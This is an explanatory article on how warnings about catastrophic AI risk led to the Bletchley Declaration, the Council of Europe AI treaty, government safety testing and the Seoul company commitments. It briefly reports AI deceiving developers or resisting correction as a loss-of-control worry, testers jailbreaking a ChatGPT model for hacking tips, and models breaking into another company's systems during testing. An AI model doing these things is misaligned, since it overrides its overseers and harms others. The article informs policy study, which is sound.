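# Concern about catastrophic AI risk and the international declarations it led to, from Bletchley to the United Nations

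## What these declarations are and how catastrophic AI risk reached governments

Since 2023, governments have responded to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe by holding summits, issuing joint declarations and, increasingly, acting through the United Nations. The best known of the resulting texts is the Bletchley Declaration, from a summit in England in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Companies that build the most advanced AI made safety pledges, and the UN General Assembly passed resolutions and set up a scientific panel. Nearly all of these texts are voluntary. Some explicitly mention catastrophic risk, while others deal mainly with development, human rights or access to the technology.

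### Catastrophic risk and frontier AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Misuse is when someone uses AI to do harm deliberately. For example, a person with no training in biology might get step-by-step help from a model in making a pathogen. An accident is harm that nobody intends, such as when a system that runs part of a power grid fails in conditions its developers never tested. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The usual worry is that training leaves a capable system with goals its developers did not intend, and that the system then deceives them or resists correction because correction would interfere with those goals. Much of the public argument in 2023 was about human extinction, the extreme case, but an engineered epidemic that killed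 millions would also count as a catastrophe.

A developer can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by restricting who can use it. Neither step helps much against a system that misbehaves on its own, which could happen inside the company before release.

Governments mostly use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also includes danger in its definition of a frontier model, which is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. It gives four examples of such capabilities: letting a non-expert design and make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human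 control through deception.

They chose "could" because safety work has to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They judged that the models on the market in mid-2023 did not yet pose severe risks of this kind, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. The definition leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a drug-discovery program that researchers set to look for toxic molecules. It produced over 40,000 candidates, some of them known chemical weapons. The group suggested using the computing power spent on training as a first rule of thumb, and admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation.

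They argued that special rules were needed because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is released, and models spread quickly, which lets people get round safeguards. They concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough and discussed licences for developers. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Some critics of such proposals suspected large companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals could not afford to meet.

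### From joint statement to treaty

A declaration is a joint political statement by governments. It creates no legal duty, but if a government signs one and then ignores it, other governments can cite the text against it. Company pledges are similar, though national law sometimes gives them a little more force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a firm whose public promises deceive consumers, but this is a weak way to enforce a promise about internal safety tests.

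UN General Assembly resolutions carry authority because all 193 member states have a vote. The Assembly adopts them by consensus, when no state objects and no vote is held, or by recorded vote, which counts the states for, against and abstaining. Resolutions can only make recommendations to states, but within the UN they can create new bodies and fund them. The Security Council has the power to bind every member state, and it held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023.

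A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. A state that has signed but not ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but is not bound by its terms. Ratification often needs parliamentary approval, so it can come years after signature, and some signatories never ratify.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The first international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, comes from the Council of Europe and deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union (EU). GPPi, a Berlin think tank, calls the treaty a landmark and contrasts its legal obligations with the non-binding texts that preceded it.

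The treaty's origins predate the alarm of 2023. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces them to May 2019, when the organisation's ministers called for a study of whether a legal framework on AI was feasible. The study, from December 2020, offered as one option a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in carrying them out. The reasoning was that detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would join a looser text more readily. By the Council of Europe's account, its 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, then took part in two years of drafting. Some of the sessions were confidential, but from the published drafts Stoyanova concludes that the negotiators lowered the level of protection,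 notably by deciding to regulate private companies only indirectly.

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it will do. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, contains three such declarations. Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act of 2024.

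The treaty does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These are large gaps for catastrophic risk, because they exclude military AI and probably much of the period in which a company trains a frontier model and tests it internally. Parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that arise in research.

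Within that scope, parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking account of how severe and probable the harm is. Where appropriate, they must require testing before first use. Each party must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with those values. The treaty does not mention catastrophe or loss of control, though the duty to prevent harm to human rights arguably covers them, since a catastrophe would violate the right to life.

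The treaty's enforcement provisions are weak. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and sets up its own independent oversight. The treaty has no court of its own, so states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave at a few months' notice. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law quoted by SecurityWeek, called the principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she questioned whether anyone could enforce them. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticizes the rule on private companies as unclear, a serious fault when companies do so much of the development. It also describes the security exemption as a blanket one, which is a slight overstatement because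 the exemption carries a condition about international law.

Stoyanova is less pessimistic. She thinks abstract duties need not be weak, because the treaty's principles can guide the interpretation of human rights law, and the European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other treaties when it interprets its own. That is plausible for Europe, but it does little to constrain a developer in California, since the court has no jurisdiction over the United States.

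The treaty is not yet binding on anyone. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine, plus the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. Even if the other four had arrived on 23 October, the treaty would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027. China took no part in the drafting, so it could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

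### How the warnings reached governments in 2023

Concern about catastrophe reached governments by a different and much faster route. A small group of researchers and philosophers had worried about AI catastrophe for decades. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT, and ministers could now try the technology themselves. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model that, by OpenAI's account, scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam.

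The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter dated 22 March titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted laboratories to use it to agree on shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. If the companies did not stop quickly, the signatories said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 1,000 people had signed by the end of the month, and the total later passed 30,000. The signatories included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

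No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Researchers who wanted more regulation also criticized the letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential critique of large language models, replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few firms. This dispute over priorities recurred in most of the later diplomacy.

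Governments at first focused on issues other than catastrophic risk. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country at the end of March on privacy grounds, and the service returned four weeks later. The British government published a white paper on AI on 29 March that proposed no new regulator.

The tone changed in May. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google and began to warn publicly about the technology. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. The White House also announced $140 million for new research institutes and said the companies' models would be publicly tested at a hacker convention that August. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models. A Reuters/Ipsos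 poll that week found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation.

On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The official account listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The most famous warning of the year came six days later, so it cannot have been what first introduced Sunak to the idea.

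On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the warning, a one-sentence statement that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, as it should for threats like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Unlike the March letter, the statement contained no request that anyone stop or do anything in particular, which helps explain why the heads of three leading developers could sign it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. He argued that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet.

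Sunak responded to the sentence by saying that his government was looking at it "very carefully". On 7 June, on a visit to Washington, he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address in September. By then Sunak had also chosen Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written in April that the world must slow the race to "God-like AI", to chair a new government taskforce with a £100 million budget.

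President Joe Biden's administration first sought pledges from AI companies. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside their companies test models before release, and to protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that make a model work. The dangers to test for included a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and its ability to copy itself. Eight more companies joined in September.

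Much the same list appeared in the work of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Its leaders had launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in that city in May, suggesting governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics. On 30 October they endorsed eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code also covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities and models that replicate themselves. This language of catastrophic risk apparently came partly from the companies' own pledges. The code is voluntary. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a voluntary scheme for companies to report publicly on how they apply it.

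On the same day in October, Biden signed an executive order that went further than any of these international texts. It legally required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about the training and share the results of safety tests. The requirement applied only within the United States and lasted until President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

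Sunak had set out his own view at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, six days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He added that experts disagreed about this and that people need not lose sleep over it now, and he said Britain would not rush to regulate.

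## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Sunak called it the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks, though the G7's code, issued two days earlier, had listed many of the same dangers. The declaration was new in that both the United States and China agreed to it. The summit also produced a statement on testing models before release, a plan for a scientific report and a promise of more summits. China joined all of these except the statement on testing.

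### Why Britain called the summit

The UK government's press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the extinction statement of the previous week. It also said that Britain's AI sector contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people, and claimed that leaving the EU let the country act faster. Sunak hoped to host a global AI regulator and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), but the summit produced neither.

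Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave a more technical reason when MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned him the following week. In the transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he said OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and said nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do. Clifford admitted that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

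The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) limited the summit's focus to two dangers, misuse and loss of control. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and existing international processes.

### The guests and the dispute over China

The government planned for about 100 participants, and around 150 came. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 27 foreign governments (Russia's is not among them), seven international bodies, 40 names from industry and 46 from universities and civil society. The list includes the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI.

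The invitation to China caused the most trouble in Britain. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed it in September, during a row about alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row* reported his argument that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Sunak asking him to withdraw the invitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her letter as saying that Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". The Independent reported that she also said no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. That objection would have had more force against a treaty, because the declaration asks so little of any government that China could hardly break it.

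Sunak defended the invitation in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), saying there could be no serious AI strategy without at least trying to engage all the leading powers. On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and both called for international cooperation (*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, 2023). *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported that Wu also wanted an "open, fair, and effective" international framework.

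On the second day the organisers held two separate meetings. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired one for ministers from every country, which Wu attended. Sunak chaired the other, on testing, for "like-minded" countries and AI companies. Britain did not disclose Wu's attendance, and he was missing from the group photograph, so a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China. A day later the Chinese ministry said that Wu had taken part, as Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported, but it declined to explain why China had not backed the testing agreement.

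Clifford told MPs that there had been no disagreement. He said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. He added that Britain had no broad security cooperation with China to support something as intrusive as model testing. The commercial part of this argument is now out of date. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the US government's testing institute had since evaluated China's DeepSeek.

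### What the declaration says

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) has ten paragraphs. The first two are mostly about AI's benefits. The governments want AI that is safe and "human-centric". They hope to use it in health, education, food security and climate policy, and to further the UN's development goals.

The declaration's third paragraph covers AI systems already in use. It lists human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the matters that need attention, and adds the risk of deceptive content. The governments call all of this urgent, but they assign no specific tasks and only welcome the work of other bodies.

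The declaration discusses catastrophe in its fourth paragraph, which defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". Read literally, that sets the threshold at the level of the most advanced models of November 2023, which many cheap models have since passed. The paragraph also covers narrow systems with harmful capabilities, which Anderljung and colleagues had left out of their definition. According to Clifford, people already disagreed about what counted as frontier AI before the negotiations began.

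The governments then warn that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people want. They say they are concerned because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They are most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the possibility that frontier systems will amplify disinformation. In the declaration's best-known sentence, they then write that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which they attribute to the models' "most significant capabilities".

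The governments, which disagreed about much else, had accepted in writing that AI could cause a catastrophe, including one that nobody intended. They did not estimate how likely this was or say that any existing model was dangerous, and Clifford told MPs that he thought the risk from the models of the day was relatively low. The declaration also does not mention extinction, although Sunak had quoted the extinction statement in his speech six days earlier.

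In the fifth paragraph, the governments resolve to cooperate more closely to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, through existing bodies and future summits. They also say that countries should consider regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate", and that each may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. This was easy to sign both for the EU, which was then negotiating a binding AI Act, and for Britain, which planned no AI law. The sixth paragraph adds that companies, academics and civil society all have a role, and that developing countries should get help to build their own AI capacity.

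The declaration's demands on developers are in its seventh paragraph, which says that those building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. The governments "encourage" them to be open about their plans for measuring, monitoring and mitigating harmful capabilities. The declaration does not require developers to submit models for outside inspection or to stop at any risk threshold, and no company signed it.

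In the eighth paragraph, the governments set an agenda to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies for dealing with them, acknowledging that "our approaches may differ". Those policies include more transparency from companies, tools for safety testing and greater expertise inside government. In the last two paragraphs, the governments promise to support an international research network and a continuing global dialogue, and say they look forward to meeting again in 2024.

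Clifford said the organisers had to keep the text "relatively high-level". When MPs asked which points had been hardest to agree, he would not describe the negotiations, but he named three questions that remained open. One was whether developers should publish their most powerful models for anyone to download and adapt. Supporters of open models value the transparency and do not want a few American companies to control the technology, while opponents point out that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. The declaration does not mention open models. The other two questions were whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety problems, and what role countries that use AI but do not build it should have.

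The 28 countries were:

- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- **The Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

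The EU signed in its own right. New Zealand was invited but joined only on 23 October 2024, as the 29th country.

### The summit's other results

| Result | Participants | Did China join? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Support for a scientific report, 2 November | 29 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Statement on safety testing, 2 November | 10 countries, the EU and nine companies | No |
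| Further summits in South Korea and France | All participants | Yes |

Mexico, which did not sign the declaration, also backed the scientific report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, and the participating countries were to nominate experts to advise him. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) specified that Bengio's report would summarise existing research on frontier AI and make no policy recommendations. Sunak modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The work became the International AI Safety Report.

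The written testing agreement is much weaker than the speeches about it suggest. Sunak, in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), called it a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before their release. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) used the stronger version in its headline but called the agreement non-binding in the article. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to provide access for tests of extreme national security risks, and referred the MPs to the published statement.

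That statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), does not mention access. Its participants were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Under the statement, developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests, and governments have an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate models before and after release. Governments also "plan" to invest in testing and to share results where they can do so safely.

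The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) goes slightly further, stating that the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models. Neither document gives a deadline or specifies what should happen if a model turns out to be dangerous. Clifford conceded that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

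Participants also discussed stronger measures but left them for later summits. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that governments might presume certain models dangerous until developers proved them safe, or test models early in training. One proposal was that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch.

### How the companies kept the testing agreement

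Britain had been negotiating access to AI models since before the summit. In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what that meant. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), British officials first asked for the weights, which would have let them examine a model more deeply. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then ask for the same. The officials gave way once they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

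A company could still watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. The companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the testers could ask it about a harmless one that takes the same skills to make.

The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which Sunak had announced in his October speech, was responsible for the testing. By early 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted to know how long tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a risk, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. In May the Commons science committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been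 unable to access unreleased models. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the committee said this would undermine the institute's mission if true. Its press release, carried by Wired-Gov, referred to "some developers' models", so the suggestion was that only some developers had refused access.

The record improved after that. By January 2025, TIME reported, the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The US government's institute, founded at the same time as the British one, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their models before release. The number of models released without such a test is hard to establish, because the British institute often keeps confidential both its results and whether a company acted on them. The Bletchley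 statement contained no definite promise, so a company that withheld a model from testing could say it had not broken one.

Even a completed test gives less assurance of safety than the speeches implied. The government had said from the start, as Pinsent Masons reported, that the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluation was too weak to rule out all risks.

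Companies still cooperate by choice. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, wrote that no rulebook obliged developers to share their models for evaluation in September 2025. Hersey described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with the testing bodies, while civil society groups worried that Google DeepMind was using a new way of releasing models to get round its commitments. AI Today's *US testing agreements expand pre-release AI model oversight* lists the agreements that the US institute, renamed CAISI under Trump, made with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. At least five of the nine companies in the Bletchley statement have therefore agreed to testing by the US government.

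Testers at the British institute recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The testers pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

The American arrangements have become harder to follow. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a model-evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start.

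That month Meta became the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. A government check shortly before release comes too late for such accidents. The proposal to involve governments early in training, which the participants at Bletchley postponed, might at least have allowed an outsider to notice them.

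### The criticisms and the organisers' answers

The summit's diplomacy impressed many observers. Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that British officials had "engineered a major diplomatic breakthrough". The article was for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on the guest list. Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak could justifiably claim some successes and seemed to have withstood the controversy over China.

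The most common complaint about the summit was that it focused on catastrophic risk at the expense of harms that AI was already causing. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls for a wider agenda weeks before the event, and Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that experts made the same complaint after Sunak's October speech. Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department, told MPs that the split between groups concerned with catastrophic risk and those concerned with present harms was "massively oversold", since the guests included both. Clifford rejected the distinction between short-term and long-term risk because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He also described a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working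 class.

So bias was discussed. But the critics were right that the summit's focus was narrow, since the government's own introduction to it had said that such harms were best dealt with elsewhere. The committee pressed Mian on whether anyone was dealing with them. Greg Clark, its chair, read out draft US rules on how federal agencies use AI in policing, immigration decisions and tenant screening. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to report on their algorithms, which by Clark's count had produced six reports in over a year. When Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings, from disrupting an election, Mian did not know. The government had set out its programme of legislation the day before, and it did not include an AI bill.

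Other critics feared regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the body that is supposed to oversee it. According to the UK government's reply, a parliamentary committee later recommended stronger governance and transparency at the institute to guard against this. Clifford disagreed that the summit was an example of regulatory capture. He said that companies building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny, and that the burden fell on a few very large corporations and spared small businesses. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that big developers wanted rules to keep out smaller rivals, but it does not address the institute's dependence on the goodwill of the companies it tests, which the dispute over weights had already shown. Irving told TIME that such a relationship was hard to avoid "if you're in a purely voluntary regime".

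The last complaint was about who was missing. Only three African countries and two Latin American countries signed the declaration. The organisers replied that they needed a small meeting to make progress, and Clifford pointed out that the signatories accounted for most of the world's population and economic output. The population claim is true largely because China and India signed. Britain also announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support AI work in Africa.

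All the companies then able to train the largest models were in the United States, London or China, and Clifford told MPs it was still an open question whether this concentration was right. The testing statement reflects the same divide, since only rich countries and the EU backed it. Other countries where a model is in use may receive the results if the testing governments think it safe and appropriate to share them.

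## The company commitments made in Seoul in May 2024

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Government leaders and ministers issued separate statements, and 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which went further than either. The companies promised to write down how much risk would be too much, and not to build or release a model that exceeded that limit. At Bletchley, governments had only encouraged developers to be open about their plans.

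### The two government statements

The page *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) reproduces both government texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration on the first day. The same ten countries had backed the statement on safety testing at Bletchley, so China was again not among them. The declaration treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and does not mention catastrophe. An annex on safety science led to the international network of AI safety institutes. The leaders only "note" the companies' promises, which stops short of endorsing them.

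Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement the next day. China, Brazil and Ireland, which had all signed at Bletchley, did not sign it. Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time. One Chinese company, Zhipu, joined the company commitments, although its government had signed neither Seoul statement.

The ministers were more specific about catastrophe than the Bletchley signatories had been. They described a severe risk from models that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and another from models that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The Bletchley Declaration had referred to the second risk only vaguely, as "issues of control".

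The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this plan as a first step towards global standards. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds, so companies were still responsible for setting them.

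### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the commitments, lists the first 16 signatories. Ten were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. Four more joined later: 01.AI and MiniMax of China, and Magic and Nvidia of the United States. The UK government last added names to its page of the same title (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

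The commitments have eight numbered clauses:

- **Clause I, assessment.** Companies assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider the results of outside evaluations, again as appropriate.
- **Clause II, thresholds.** Companies set out the point at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They explain how they chose it, give specific examples, and take advice from trusted outsiders such as their home governments.
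- **Clause III, safeguards.** Companies explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting its weights from theft.
- **Clause IV, stopping.** Companies set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They go ahead only if they judge that the risk left after safeguards is below it. If no safeguard can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
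- **Clause V, improvement.** Companies keep investing in their ability to do all of this.
- **Clause VI, accountability.** Companies assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the promises.
- **Clause VII, transparency.** Companies report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share more detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments.
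- **Clause VIII, outsiders.** Companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

To show they were doing this, the companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. They said their approaches might change as the science developed, and that they would publicly explain any changes and the reasons for them.

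Clause IV is unusually strong for a voluntary text because it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own risk threshold, tests its own model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A company that sets a very high threshold can comply and still release a dangerous model. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company somewhat behind the leaders could argue that little of the text applies to it.

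The British institute had trouble getting access to unreleased models, which was a reason to doubt voluntary promises. The science department answered such doubts by saying that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Who published a framework

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists three signatories that had safety frameworks before the summit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The idea therefore predates Seoul, though Google DeepMind's framework came out only days before the summit.

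The deadline did affect other companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from soon after the Paris summit, contains 12 frameworks, nine more than existed before Seoul. Several companies published theirs in the week or so before Paris, which was hardly a coincidence. xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counted neither among the 12. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

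So 12 of the 20 signatories, including ten of the original 16, had published a framework by about the deadline. That number does not seem to have grown since. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, still found 12 frameworks and the same six companies without one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) again found no published framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai.

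DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the strongest Chinese developers, never signed the Seoul commitments. They and Zhipu have signed a separate set of safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry, but none of the three has published its own framework. One of the Index's reviewers dismissed such signatures as "generic".

### How independent reviewers scored the frameworks

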